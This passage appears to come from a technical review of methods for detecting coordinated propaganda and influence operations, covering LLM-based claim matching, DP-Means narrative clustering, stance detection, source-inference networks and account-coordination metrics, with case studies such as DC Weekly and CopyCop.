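Other evidence supports this grouping. The 17 accounts had no followers or descriptions, were all created between 4 and 9 May 2021, and posted in sequence at fixed times. But the study does not report how many of the 1,047 rewordings human readers would accept as true matches. Twitter had also already removed every account in the data for coordinated activity, which makes any given match more likely to be real. Nearly half of the reworded posts were about *The Walking Dead*. In a sample of ordinary users, fans might well write similar posts about the same episode without coordinating.

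Operators already use language models to vary short posts. *PromptPasta* (2025), an investigation by the company Alethea, describes at least 400 accounts on X that posted machine-written variations on messages supporting figures and policies associated with the second Trump administration. The rephrased texts in D3lta's test approximate such posts fairly well, but they may be easier to match because ChatGPT reworded a single original. Posts that a model writes from the same prompt have no common original and may differ more from one another.

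### Reducing an article to its claims

D3lta's embedding model suits texts of up to two or three sentences. A news article may make a dozen claims, and a single embedding blends them. In the biolabs study, Waight and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, extract the claims from each article before comparing them.

GPT-4o first summarised each article in seven to ten English sentences, whatever the original language. Two further prompts turned the summary into a list of claims, including statements about causes and about what ought to happen, and a list of people, places, objects and events. For an article about Russia's ambassador to the United Nations, for example, the second list contained the ambassador, two American officials and the pathogens he mentioned.

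The summaries make articles more alike in length, style and language, so the comparison depends less on how each journalist writes. They also discard information that no later step can recover. For example, a ten-sentence summary of an article about energy prices may leave out a single sentence about biolabs.

Next, the researchers used two filters to reduce the 6.09 million pairs of articles to a manageable number. First, they computed an embedding for each summary and kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.7, which left 392,320. They then scored those pairs with a cross-encoder, a model that reads both summaries together and returns a single similarity score. This is slower than comparing embeddings but usually more accurate. A cut-off of 0.5 left 64,677 pairs, about 1% of the original number. The two filters kept 116 of 121 pairs that people had already judged to match, and they cut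 the cost of the final step from about $23,000 to $250.

In that final step, GPT-4o received the two lists of subjects and answered yes or no to whether they covered "the vast majority" of the same people, places, objects and events. If it answered yes, it then answered the same question about the claims. A pair had to pass both tests to count as a match.

The phrase "the vast majority" makes this a strict test. If one article consists entirely of the Russian ministry's allegations and another repeats them in three paragraphs of a long report on the war, the model should answer no, because most of their claims differ even though both contain the narrative. The method is therefore better suited to finding two versions of the same story than to finding every article that contains a particular allegation.

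The researchers also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o, training it further on about 600 pairs that people had labelled. They deliberately included near misses that other methods had mistaken for matches.

### How they built a gold standard

To measure recall, the researchers needed pairs of articles that people had judged to match. Random sampling would have produced almost none, so they began with 250 Russian state media articles. For each one, they ranked articles that other outlets had published within five days by their similarity to it. For most of the starting articles, they chose at random whether to rank by shared vocabulary or by embeddings, so that the test would not favour either kind of method. Research assistants read down each list until they reached five articles in a row on a different subject.

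The assistants judged 1,631 pairs and found 121 matches. The researchers used these pairs to choose thresholds and refine prompts, so they collected another 47 matches the same way for the final test. To measure precision, they randomly sampled the pairs each method flagged and usually had three assistants vote on each pair.

This is much stronger evidence than a case study, but the recall set includes only matches that appeared near the top of at least one ranking. The test therefore leaves out the least obvious matches and probably overstates every method's recall. The final set is also small, with only 47 matches. The fine-tuned model found 23 of them (49%), with a rough 95% confidence interval of 35% to 63%.

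### How the rival measures compared

The researchers tested five alternatives on the same articles. These were five-word n-grams, the cross-encoder on its own, GPT-4o without fine-tuning, a topic model (which groups articles by the words they tend to use), and Relatio (a tool that extracts statements of who did what to whom). The table gives the results, including the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R).

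| Method | Pairs flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-word n-grams, cosine similarity above 0.2 | 2,114 | 53% | 6% | 11% |
| Topic model | 34,210 | 10% | 28% | 15% |
| Relatio | 17,797 | 10% | 34% | 16% |
| Cross-encoder alone | 22,036 | 30% | 45% | 36% |
| Full method, GPT-4o without fine-tuning | 18,138 | 37% | 66% | 47% |
| Full method, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 4,204 | 79% | 49% | 60% |

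The n-gram method found only three of the 47 matches. Its precision was 53%, lower than one might expect for copied text, and rose only to 60% for pairs with a similarity above 0.6. A likely reason is that journalists reuse background paragraphs. Two articles can share half their text while reporting different events, and the assistants accepted only pairs that made the same claim about the same event.

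The gap between n-grams and the fine-tuned model is probably smaller across the whole collection than in the recall test. Multiplying each method's number of flagged pairs by its precision gives an estimate of how many true matches it found, about 1,100 for n-grams and 3,300 for the fine-tuned model. By this estimate, n-grams found a third as many, compared with about an eighth in the recall test. The difference makes sense because every pair in the recall test included a Russian state media article, and American outlets rarely copied those word for word but copied each other that way much more often.

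Fine-tuning doubled the precision but lost some true matches. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o tended to match articles about similar events on different days. One false match paired a report from before a NATO summit with one from after it, because both described how the United States might respond if Russia used nuclear weapons. The human readers treated these as different events. Someone who wants to follow an argument over several months might prefer to count such pairs as matches, and by that definition the original model's precision would be higher.

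The fine-tuned model learned from articles about biolabs, so researchers studying another subject would need to label new examples. The tests used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and newer models might do better.

### What the biolabs study found

Waight and colleagues used the fine-tuned model to compare two kinds of American outlet. Among 369 biolabs articles on low-quality news sites, 52 shared a narrative with a Russian state media article, or 14.1%. Among 683 articles from popular mainstream outlets, 37 did, or 5.4%. (The paper prints 16.4% and 5.7%, apparently because it divided the matching articles by the non-matching ones.)

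Low-quality sites reuse more material in general, which explains part of their greater overlap with Russian state media. They also matched other American outlets more often than mainstream outlets did, though by a smaller margin. Mainstream outlets, however, were more likely to match Ukrainian media, so general reuse does not explain the whole difference.

The n-gram method would have missed much of this, since it found no mainstream articles that shared text with Russian state media. For matches between American outlets, however, it gave similar results to the fine-tuned model, which suggests that these outlets mostly shared stories by copying them. Whether a researcher needs to compare meanings therefore depends partly on which publishers they study.

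The researchers warn that their method also links neutral reports of the same event, which may quote the same officials, so the 5.4% figure is not an estimate of how often mainstream outlets fell for propaganda. About a fifth of the pairs that the model flags are wrong, and it misses about half of the true ones. The comparison between the two kinds of outlet holds only if these errors affect both to a similar degree.

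### DC Weekly switches from copying to rewriting

Humans presumably wrote most of the American articles in the biolabs study. The influence operation behind DC Weekly, a website that posed as a conservative news outlet in Washington, used a language model instead.

In *Infektion's Evolution*, Linvill and Warren (2023) found no sign that any of the site's 17 listed journalists existed. The profiles of "Jessica Devlin", its senior political correspondent, and another invented reporter each used a photograph of the author Judy Batalion. The site belonged to a Russia-linked campaign that spread at least twelve fabricated stories. In one, a supposed former Cartier employee claimed in a video that Ukraine's first lady had spent $1.1 million in the company's New York shop. The Italian news site Open identified her as a student and salon manager who lived in St Petersburg.

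Stories like this were a tiny part of DC Weekly's output. Most of its articles were news from other outlets, which probably served to make the site look genuine. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) downloaded the site's archive before the campaign became public and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. They traced every story published until 20 September to a few other websites, mainly the far-right Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. The operators had copied the text word for word, except that they occasionally replaced the source's name with their own.

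From 20 September, searches for snippets of DC Weekly's articles returned nothing. The researchers could still often match a story to an original, now usually from Fox News or Russian state media, because both contained the same facts, people, quotations and accompanying media and were published on the same day. One article from the first day included the notice: "This article has been generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model."

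Software could use several of these clues. Long quotations survive rewriting, so a search for shared passages could still find them, although every outlet that covers a speech may quote the same lines. An identical photograph or video also survives rewriting, but a text-matching tool would not detect it. The publication date reduces the number of candidates. Finding the same pairs in a general collection of news would still be much harder, because Wack and colleagues already knew that the site was fake and that it drew on only a few sources.

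The operators' instructions created another difficulty for matching. A note that the model left in one article described its tone as critical of American support for Ukraine and cynical about NATO. A rewritten story that adds opinions may fail a test that requires most of its claims to match the original. The fabricated stories had no original at Fox News or RT, so matching could expose how DC Weekly produced its ordinary news but miss the stories that the site existed to promote.

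Rewriting did not seem to reduce the site's output or make it less convincing. DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the switch. In a survey experiment with 880 Americans, articles about Ukraine published after the switch were about as persuasive as earlier ones, and readers found the site equally credible.

### Traces of the rewriting process

A newer paper, *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026), shows the same technique on a larger network. It uses 2,646 French articles from 84 websites in CopyCop, a network that spreads material for the pro-Russian operation Storm-1516. It compares them with 2,385 human-written articles on related subjects from the French press group SIPA Ouest-France.

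The researchers used a language model to look for accidental traces of machine writing, such as comments on the instructions or stray English phrases. It found them on 50 of the 84 sites but in only 238 articles, or 9% of the collection. Such mistakes can help expose a site, but an analyst who relied on them alone would miss most of its articles.

One article included the model's instructions as a ten-point checklist. The model had to rewrite the source article in French, change the wording while preserving the essence and the characters, and remove references to other media. It also had to condemn President Macron and Ukraine's leaders, speak well of Vladimir Putin and not add people whom the original did not mention.

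These instructions would weaken some of the clues that exposed DC Weekly. Removing references to other media hides the source. The CopyCop articles also contained fewer quotations, which appeared in 11% of their sentences on average, compared with 32% in the French press. The added criticism of Macron and Zelensky would make each article's claims less like the original's and more like those of other articles in the network.

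The rewriting still left a lot of repeated text. After the researchers excluded duplicates, nearly 10% of the CopyCop articles shared more than half of their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of the press articles. Methods for finding copied text could therefore connect some of the sites to each other, even where they could not connect an article to its source.

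Icard and colleagues also had seven language models rewrite the articles and measured how much each one changed, on the premise that a model changes machine-written text less than human writing. The results pointed to models from Meta's Llama 3 family and perhaps to some from the French company Mistral. The test can help show that a machine wrote an article, but it cannot identify the article that the machine started from.

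Names may be a better guide to the source, because the checklist required the model to keep the original characters and add no new ones. An analyst could search for articles from the same few days that mention the same unusual combination of people and places, then compare their claims. Icard and colleagues did not evaluate how closely the model followed the instruction not to add characters, so it is unclear how well this search would work.

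## Grouping passages into narratives and following them between sites

Matching claims or names works best when an analyst already has a suspicious article or at least a subject in mind. In three studies, Stanford University researchers started without either, collecting what a set of websites published and using an algorithm to group similar passages. *Happenstance* covers ten pro-Russian propaganda sites. *Specious Sites* (Hanley, Kumar and Durumeric, 2023) covers 1,334 websites that earlier work had labelled unreliable. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric, 2025) covers 4,076 sites, about half of them reliable.

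| | Russian state media (2022) | Unreliable sites (2023) | English-language news (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 10 | 1,334 | 4,076 |
| Period | 1 January to 5 April 2022 | 1 January to 1 November 2022 | 1 January 2022 to 1 July 2023 |
| Articles | 2,683 | 1.9 million | 29.0 million |
| Unit of text | Sentence | Passage of up to 100 words | Passage of up to 100 words |
| Clustering | UMAP and HDBSCAN | DP-Means | DP-Means |
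| Clusters | 1,056 | 52,036 | 146,212 |
| Precision in hand checks | 98.9% | 98.9% | 99.3% |

The researchers still chose the sites in advance and, for the Russian study, kept only articles that mentioned Ukraine. The two later studies define a narrative as a set of documents about the same event or issue, which is looser than requiring the documents to share a claim.

### From web pages to passages

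For *Specious Sites*, software visited every website daily and saved the homepage and the pages it linked to. A parser extracted each article's text and publication date. The researchers also gathered Common Crawl's copies of the same sites, but fewer than 1% of the articles appeared only in those copies, so the daily visits probably missed little.

Next, the software split the articles into passages, because a single embedding would blend all of an article's claims. The 1.9 million articles produced 25.3 million passages, about 13 per article. *Happenstance* used single sentences, which are more likely to contain only one idea but can make little sense alone. For example, "The ministry denied this" could belong to hundreds of stories.

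The researchers then used a language model called MPNet to turn each passage into an embedding of 768 numbers. They had first adapted the model to the language of these sites without human labels. To do this, they embedded each training passage twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and trained the model to place the two embeddings close together and far from those of other passages.

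### How DP-Means forms clusters

The best-known clustering algorithm, k-means, requires the researcher to choose the number of clusters, k, in advance. This is a problem for news, because nobody knows how many stories a thousand websites will publish next week. The algorithm groups unrelated stories together if k is too small and splits single stories across clusters if k is too large.

Brian Kulis and Michael Jordan introduced DP-Means in *Revisiting k-means* (2011). It replaces k with a limit on how far a point can be from the centre of its cluster. (DP stands for Dirichlet process, a statistical model in which the number of groups can grow with the data.) With cosine similarity as the measure, it works as follows:

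1. Start with one cluster, centred on the average of all the passages.
2. Compare each passage with every centre. If the nearest centre is similar enough, the passage joins that cluster. If not, it starts a new one.
3. Recompute each centre as the average of its members' embeddings.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the clusters stop changing.

Some limit is necessary because the closest possible fit would give every passage its own cluster. As *Dirichlet Process-based Robust Clustering using the Median-of-Means Estimator* (2023) sets out, the original algorithm minimises the squared distances between points and their centres plus a fixed cost for each cluster. *Small-Variance Nonparametric Clustering on the Hypersphere* (2016) adapts this to the angles between vectors. If t is the similarity threshold, the algorithm maximises

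J = Σ cos(xᵢ, μᵢ) − (1 − t)K

where xᵢ is a passage's embedding, μᵢ is the centre of its cluster and K is the number of clusters. At a threshold of 0.60, each cluster costs 0.40. Suppose a passage has a similarity of 0.55 to the nearest centre. Joining that cluster adds 0.55 to the total, whereas starting a new cluster adds 1 − 0.40 = 0.60, because the passage matches itself perfectly. It therefore starts a new cluster. A passage with a similarity of 0.65 would join the existing one. The number of clusters follows from the threshold and the data, so nobody has to set it.

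Hanley and colleagues used a faster version by Dinari and Freifeld. It first compares all the passages with the existing centres, then starts a new cluster around the passage furthest from its nearest centre. The comparisons don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can do many at once.

They also ran the algorithm one day at a time. Each day it started with the previous day's centres and adjusted them using only the roughly 100,000 new passages, so it never had to regroup the whole archive. Clustering ten months of news took the equivalent of a day and a half. Comparing every pair of passages would have taken about 320 trillion comparisons. Comparing each passage once with the 52,036 final centres would take 1.3 trillion, but the real number was higher because the algorithm goes over the passages several times and the researchers discarded some clusters at the end.

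Working through the news in order has the drawback that the order affects the result, as Kulis and Jordan noted of the original algorithm. In an invented example, embeddings are compass directions, and passages A, B and C point to 0°, 40° and 70°. With a threshold of 0.60, a passage can join a cluster whose centre is within 53°. If A, B and C appear on successive days, B joins A and the centre moves to 20°. C is then 50° away, so it joins too. But if C appears before B, it is too far from A, at 70°, and starts a second cluster. B then joins C because C is nearer, so the same three passages form two narratives instead of one.

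### Choosing a threshold

A higher threshold produces narrower clusters, and more of them. To choose one, Hanley and colleagues tested their embeddings on a public collection of news articles that people had graded for similarity. The F1 score peaked at 0.809 near a threshold of 0.60. (The paper calls 0.60 a minimum "distance", but the tests behind it measure similarity.)

Two experts also judged 2,000 random pairs of passages at various levels of similarity. At a similarity of 0.60, 96.29% of the pairs concerned the same narrative by the study's definition, with a margin of error of 7.12 percentage points. A margin that wide implies only about 27 pairs at this level, so the evidence for the threshold is weaker than one might expect from 2,000 pairs.

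Those tests compared passages with each other, but DP-Means compares each passage with the centre of a cluster. That is an easier test to pass, because averaging cancels out many of the differences between the cluster's members. Passages in *Specious Sites* had a mean similarity of 0.688 to their cluster centre. If the centre of a large cluster is the average direction of its members, the mean similarity between two members is the square of their mean similarity to the centre, or roughly 0.47 here. Two passages in the same cluster are therefore typically less alike than the pairs the experts approved at 0.60.

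In one example from the paper, two passages with a similarity of 0.45 cover the same subject but make different claims. One warns that someone might use nuclear weapons as the fighting in Ukraine escalates, and the other gives the UN Secretary-General's reaction to Russia raising its nuclear alert level.

*Tracking the Takes and Trajectories* uses a threshold of 0.50 with a different embedding model, e5-base-v2. Different models can give the same pair of passages different scores, so this threshold does not necessarily make its clusters looser.

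### The density-based method in the 2022 study

*Happenstance* uses two other algorithms, UMAP and HDBSCAN. UMAP first reduces each embedding from 768 numbers to five, and is designed to keep similar sentences near each other. This helps because dense groups are hard to find in a space with hundreds of dimensions. HDBSCAN then groups points that are close together and surrounded by emptier space. Like DP-Means, it does not need the number of clusters in advance, but its clusters can be any shape, whereas DP-Means gathers passages around a centre.

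HDBSCAN leaves a sentence out if it does not clearly belong to any group. In *Happenstance*, 33.7% of the sentences remained outside every cluster. In one of these unclustered sentences, a Russian site answered American concerns about chemical weapons by mentioning the US use of Agent Orange in Vietnam. The researchers considered it a one-off remark because it was not part of a consistent narrative across the sites.

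DP-Means puts every passage into a cluster, even if the passage is its only member. *Specious Sites* removed clusters with fewer than 25 articles and clusters in which a single site supplied at least half of the passages. These rules remove spam and authors' biographies, but they could also remove a small influence operation. If ten fake local newspapers each published two articles about an invented scandal, the cluster of 20 articles would be removed. *Happenstance* could detect stories of that size, such as the 15 articles that mocked Bloomberg for accidentally publishing a headline about a Russian invasion three weeks before it happened.

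The older method was practical for 2,683 articles, but Hanley and colleagues found that it could not handle 100,000 new passages a day. It also had no way to add new passages to existing clusters.

### Labelling and checking the clusters

A cluster is only a list of passages, so the software has to tell the analyst what it is about. The two later studies choose keywords by pointwise mutual information, which measures how distinctive a word w is of a cluster c:

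PMI(w, c) = log₂ [P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c))]

If "pathogen" is 100 times as common in a cluster as in the whole collection, its score is log₂ 100, or about 6.6. A word such as "the", which is equally common everywhere, scores about zero.

Keywords can hide important differences between clusters. Two clusters in *Specious Sites* had keywords about children and COVID-19, but their summaries were very different. One was about which age groups could receive a vaccine, and the other was an argument that vaccination could do children more harm than good. A language model wrote these summaries from the five passages closest to each cluster's centre. They are much easier to interpret than keywords, but a claim that appears only at the edge of a cluster will not be in its summary.

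To check the clusters, Hanley and colleagues took 30 at random and read up to 500 passages from each. They found that 98.9% of the passages belonged in their clusters, with a low of 91% for the cluster about Noah's flood. For *Happenstance*, one expert read 4,095 sentences from 25 clusters. One error was a sentence about the symptoms of the Omicron coronavirus variant, which the algorithm had put in the biolabs cluster.

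These scores are far higher than the 79% precision of the fine-tuned model in Waight and colleagues' biolabs study. However, readers in that study looked for the same claim, while the Stanford researchers accepted any passage on the same event or issue. The largest cluster in *Specious Sites* contains 9,579 articles from 378 sites about the fighting in Ukraine, and the third largest is about inflation figures. Both clusters cover broad topics that could each contain many separate narratives.

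The checks also do not measure recall. To examine coverage of the US Supreme Court's abortion ruling, the researchers had to combine 121 clusters with centres similar to the main one. For the war in Ukraine they combined 432. An analyst who found a single cluster about the biolabs could easily miss related ones. The researchers report an average similarity between clusters of only 0.016, but most pairs concern unrelated subjects, so this average is weak evidence that the method separates neighbouring stories well.

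Most of what the method finds is ordinary news. In the last week of the *Specious Sites* study, the fastest-growing clusters were about an attack on Congresswoman Nancy Pelosi's husband, a deadly crowd crush in Seoul, and Elon Musk carrying a sink into Twitter's headquarters. All three events happened, although the Pelosi attack also attracted conspiracy theories. The cluster about that attack grew from no articles to 364 on 175 sites within the week, which shows that the system can detect a new story quickly.

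### When a claim and its rebuttal share a cluster

A rebuttal has to restate the claim it disputes, so claims and their rebuttals often end up in the same cluster. *Specious Sites* illustrates a similarity of 0.60 with two passages about the FBI's search of Donald Trump's home. One presents the search as part of an investigation into classified records, and the other as a pretext for terrorising a political rival.

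The Reddit results in *Happenstance* show how this can affect conclusions about influence. The researchers embedded comments posted on 11 political forums between 1 January and 15 March 2022. They matched a comment to its nearest Russian state media cluster if its similarity to the cluster's centre was at least 0.60, so a comment condemning the invasion could match as easily as one defending it. On r/Russia, 39.6% of the 53,569 comments matched, compared with 8.9% on r/politics. But the highest share, 61.8%, was on r/geopolitics, where people with differing views of Russia discuss wars and alliances.

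In hand checks, 98.3% of the matches at this threshold were correct, meaning that the comment was on the cluster's topic. At a threshold of 0.40, about 80% of r/Russia comments matched a cluster, but precision for the biolabs cluster fell to 24% because comments about Russia's Sputnik vaccine also matched it.

The researchers counted 1,132 comments about the biolabs on r/politics and only 13 on r/Russia. As a share of all comments, the subject was more than twice as common on r/politics. Many users there may have been rejecting the Russian story, so the higher share doesn't show that the forum was more sympathetic to it. Timing probably also matters, because Reddit restricted r/Russia on 1 March and its daily comments fell from about 5,170 to 118, while Russian coverage of the biolabs surged only after 6 March.

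Stance detection is one way to separate supporters from critics. A model receives a passage and a target, such as "vaccine", and classifies the passage as for, against or neutral. In *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories*, Hanley and colleagues took their targets from the clusters' keywords and kept the 5,000 most common. Classifying 96.3 million pairs of passage and target took 15 days on one graphics processor. The model had an F1 score of 0.781 on a standard test with targets it had not seen in training. It is accurate enough to compare large groups of articles, but it misclassifies many individual passages.

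Reliable and unreliable sites had 62.5% of the stories in common but often took different sides on them, which a count of shared stories would miss. About 32% of the unreliable sites' articles about Ukraine were against the country, compared with 13% for reliable sites. For vaccines, the shares were 24% and 7%.

A site's stances also predicted, with 85.9% accuracy, whether it was unreliable. For comparison, a program that labelled none of the sites unreliable would be right about 75% of the time, because only a quarter of them were unreliable.

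Stance detection can still confuse a rebuttal with the claim it quotes. The researchers selected articles with an anti-vaccine stance and estimated which sites had picked up stories from others. Among reliable sites, sciencebasedmedicine.org appeared most influenced by anti-vaccine sources. It often quotes anti-vaccine claims in its reporting, and a passage that is mostly quotation may seem anti-vaccine even if the next paragraph refutes it.

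An article's stance towards Ukraine does not show whether it endorses the biolabs story, because a writer can criticise Ukraine's government and still reject the story. *Specious Sites* tests this more directly in some cases, using a classifier that predicts whether a fact-check refutes an article passage. Of 100 refutations that the researchers checked, 94 were correct. However, the method only works after someone has published a fact-check.

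Hanley and colleagues used this classifier to estimate how quickly fact-checkers respond. The median delay after a narrative appeared was 49 days for Reuters, 55 for Politifact and 83 for the Associated Press. However, Reuters' 3,090 fact-checks matched 9,604 narratives, so many must have matched several narratives each. Some delays may therefore be counted from the first article on a broad subject, well before anyone made the claim that Reuters checked.

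### Who published first

Publication dates can suggest where a narrative began. *Happenstance* and *Specious Sites* treat a site as an originator if it published on the first day that the narrative appeared in the data, so a narrative can have several originators. *Specious Sites* also defines amplifiers as sites that publish after the first day but before coverage peaks, with an article among the first 15% on the narrative.

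*Happenstance* found that RT originated the most topics, 287. It also found that topics originated by the much smaller site katehon.com later attracted an average of 21 articles on other sites, compared with 14 for RT's, and took this as evidence of katehon.com's influence. But katehon.com was credited with 108 topics from only 62 articles in the data, nearly two per article. A simpler explanation is that its articles may have touched on many subjects at once, and broad subjects tend to attract coverage wherever they first appear.

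*Specious Sites* also reports that small sites could be influential. The correlation between a site's popularity and the later spread of narratives was only 0.23 for narratives the site originated and 0.30 for those it amplified. Conspiracy-focused sites made up 17% of the total and published 18% of the articles on COVID-19 narratives, but they originated 38% of those narratives.

The first site to carry a narrative in the data was not necessarily the first to publish it. Collection for all three studies began on 1 January 2022, when the false claim that Joe Biden had stolen the 2020 election was already more than a year old. Under the first-day rule, any site that repeated the claim at the start of the study would count as an originator. The studies also leave out articles on sites outside the list, television broadcasts and private messages.

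For example, Hanley and colleagues describe the antisemitic site infostormer.com as one of the best at spreading its narratives to other sites. They cite a story about Jim Cramer, a host on the business channel CNBC, apologising for having promoted shares in Meta. More popular sites, including hannity.com, covered it later. But Cramer is well known, so those sites could easily have seen the apology itself or read about it in a mainstream outlet that the study did not include.

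Narratives that infostormer.com originated also peaked 155 days sooner than those it joined later. The difference could reflect the type of story, since coverage of a celebrity's apology peaks within days, while a long-running argument about vaccines may peak months after its first article. The researchers describe their comparisons as correlational, so the results do not show that the site caused the other coverage.

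### Inferring who copied whom

*Tracking the Takes and Trajectories* uses the order of publication across many stories instead of relying on the first day. The NETINF algorithm treats each story as a cascade, a list of sites with the dates on which they published it. It assumes that every site after the first got the story from exactly one earlier site, and that short delays are more likely than long ones. It then builds a network one link at a time, each time adding the link that most improves the network's fit to all the cascades together.

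Suppose site A publishes a story on Monday, B on Tuesday and C on Wednesday. If the likelihood of a link falls with the delay t, in days, as e⁻ᵗ, the link from B to C scores e⁻¹, or 0.37, and the link from A to C scores e⁻², or 0.14. The algorithm would favour B as C's source, even if C had copied A. A single story is weak evidence, but if C follows B by a day in hundreds of stories, a connection of some kind becomes more plausible.

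By this method, reliable sites got 60% of their copied stories from other reliable sites and 10% from unreliable ones. For the 6,762 stories that unreliable sites covered more than either of the other groups did, reliable sites appeared to get 44% from unreliable sites. Part of that increase results from the selection, because the researchers chose stories for which most of the potential sources were unreliable. Reliable sites were also slower to pick these stories up.

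The algorithm ranked RT, Sputnik and News-Front as the most influential sources of articles hostile to Ukraine, and naturalnews.com as the leading source of anti-vaccine stories. RT and Sputnik are well-known Russian outlets, so their position at the top is some evidence that the method works.

The larger network also casts doubt on the earlier study's account of where stories began. Unreliable sites got only 27% of their copied stories from other unreliable sites, and the rest from reliable or mixed ones. *Specious Sites* includes only sites that others had labelled unreliable or biased, so it may credit one of them with a story that came from the mainstream press.

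The average delay between an original and its supposed copy was 38.4 days. News outlets that copy each other usually do so within hours or days, so many of these links probably connect sites that independently wrote about the same long-running issue. The study does not test the links against cases where the true source is known.

NETINF also selects sources only from the sites in the data. If two websites receive the same articles from a news agency and one always publishes them a day after the other, the algorithm can wrongly identify the faster site as the source. Hanley and colleagues collected only English-language articles and acknowledge that a Russian-language site may be more influential in spreading pro-Russian propaganda than any in their data. Chinese newspapers that print a compulsory script pose the same problem, because none of them is the source.

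The study's clearest discovery involved a source of this kind. The researchers divided the inferred network into communities, one of which contained 338 websites that looked like local newspapers, with names such as southindynews.com and northalaskanews.com. Domain records showed that all of them used the same registrar, and the researchers established that one company, Metric Media, owned and operated them. The sites largely repeated the same text, which the company generated by algorithm. The inferred network correctly grouped the sites, but the links between them did not represent one newsroom copying another.

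## Inferring coordination from who publishes what, and when

The text that Metric Media's websites had in common came from one owner, but independent newspapers also publish the same text when they buy it from the same agency. Researchers therefore look for stronger evidence of coordination by checking whether the same few publishers repeatedly publish the same unusual items, and whether they do so at nearly the same time. Most of this research concerns accounts on Twitter (now X), but similar reasoning applies to websites.

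### From shared items to connected groups

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, start from the assumption that unconnected users act more or less independently. They treat a "surprising lack of independence" as evidence of coordination. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose a trace that a coordinated group would probably leave, such as shared links, images, hashtags or posting times, and drop accounts with too few examples of it.
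2. List what each account shared, giving more weight to items that few accounts shared.
3. Calculate the similarity between every pair of accounts.
4. Keep only the strongest links between accounts, for example the top 0.5%.
5. Treat accounts that are still connected, directly or through others, as a group, and read what they posted.

Nearly all the network-based studies in the survey by Mannocci and colleagues follow some version of this procedure. The method doesn't require accounts to follow or mention each other, so it can connect those whose operators have avoided visible contact.

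Pacheco and colleagues tried the method on five kinds of trace. In tweets about Syria's White Helmets, they compared which messages each account had retweeted and found some groups promoting the rescue service and others attacking it. In tweets about the 2019 Hong Kong protests, they matched images by their colours, which also caught cropped or brightened copies. This produced three groups with 315 accounts in total, on both sides of the dispute.

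Researchers studying the 2018 US midterm elections looked for accounts that had posted the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. They expected an operator who paraphrased a message to keep its hashtags, because hashtags help determine who sees it. Shared hashtags could therefore connect accounts that a search for copied text would miss.

The researchers also checked whether the accounts in three of the case studies looked automated. In two, most of the coordinated accounts had scores typical of human users, so a search for bots would have missed them.

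### An example with four accounts

Suppose a collection covers 1,000 accounts, and four of them, A, B, C and D, have each shared three links. A common weight for a link is ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts in the collection and n is the number that shared the link. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula.

| Link | Accounts that shared it | Weight | A | B | C | D |
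|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News agency story | 500 | 1.10 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Viral video | 500 | 1.10 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Post on an obscure blog | 2 | 6.22 | yes | yes | no | no |
| One other link, different for each account | 10 each | 4.62 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A and B have two of their three links in common, and so do C and D. Without weights, both pairs have a cosine similarity of 2/3, or 0.67. With weights, the results are very different:

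A and B: (1.10² + 6.22²) / (1.10² + 6.22² + 4.62²) = 0.65

C and D: (1.10² + 1.10²) / (1.10² + 1.10² + 4.62²) = 0.10

The other four pairs share only the agency story and score 0.03. An analyst who kept only the strongest of the six links would group A with B.

The last step is to read the posts, because A and B might belong to an influence operation, or they might be the blog's author and her brother. A real study would probably have dropped all four accounts at the start, because three links are too few to establish a habit. Pacheco and colleagues required at least ten retweets.

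### How close in time is close enough?

Timing can strengthen the evidence. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) gives the usual reasoning that many people may share the same link, but they are unlikely to do so repeatedly within a short time of one another unless they coordinate. Researchers therefore often count a match only if both accounts act within a fixed time window.

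Researchers don't agree on how long the time window should be. The studies that Mannocci and colleagues surveyed used windows from one second to 11 days, and *Setting the clock* (Panayiotou, 2026) also reports no consensus. A window of a few seconds suits automated accounts that one operator controls, but it would miss a looser campaign in which people act on a shared message over an afternoon. A window of a day would catch that campaign, but also people who were only reacting to the same news.

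The position of the window also affects which posts match. If consecutive five-minute windows start at noon, posts at 12:00 and 12:04 match, but posts at 12:04 and 12:06 do not, although they are closer together. Overlapping windows solve this problem but require more computation.

Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, replace the window with a weight that falls gradually. The link between accounts u and v is

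w(u, v) = Σ e^(−βΔt) / (n − 1)

where the sum covers each time one account shared an item after the other. Δt is the delay, n is the number of accounts that shared the item, and β sets how quickly the weight falls. If β is 0.1 per minute and 11 accounts shared a link, two that posted it a minute apart add about 0.09 to their score. Two that posted it an hour apart add only 0.0002.

The researchers chose the value of β that gave the highest modularity, a measure of how clearly a network divides into groups. But Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) warn in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* that modularity can be high even in a random network. Choosing β this way could therefore make groups that arose by chance more distinct.

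### How much overlap would independent accounts show?

Leaving out the comparison with ordinary users can change a study's conclusion. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported that the operations of thirteen states had deliberately interacted, including Cuba's with Venezuela's and Russia's with Iran's. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the claim. Iannucci and colleagues (2026) report that once the 2025 study included ordinary accounts for comparison, no statistical evidence of coordination between states remained.

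The four-account example has the same weakness. Any link with exactly two sharers was shared by some pair of accounts, so the fact that A and B both shared the obscure blog post proves little. Suppose another link also has exactly two sharers. The 1,000 accounts form 499,500 pairs, so if all are equally active and independent, the chance that the two are A and B again is 1 in 499,500. But a collection with 1,000 such links also contains 499,500 pairs of links, so about one such coincidence should occur by chance.

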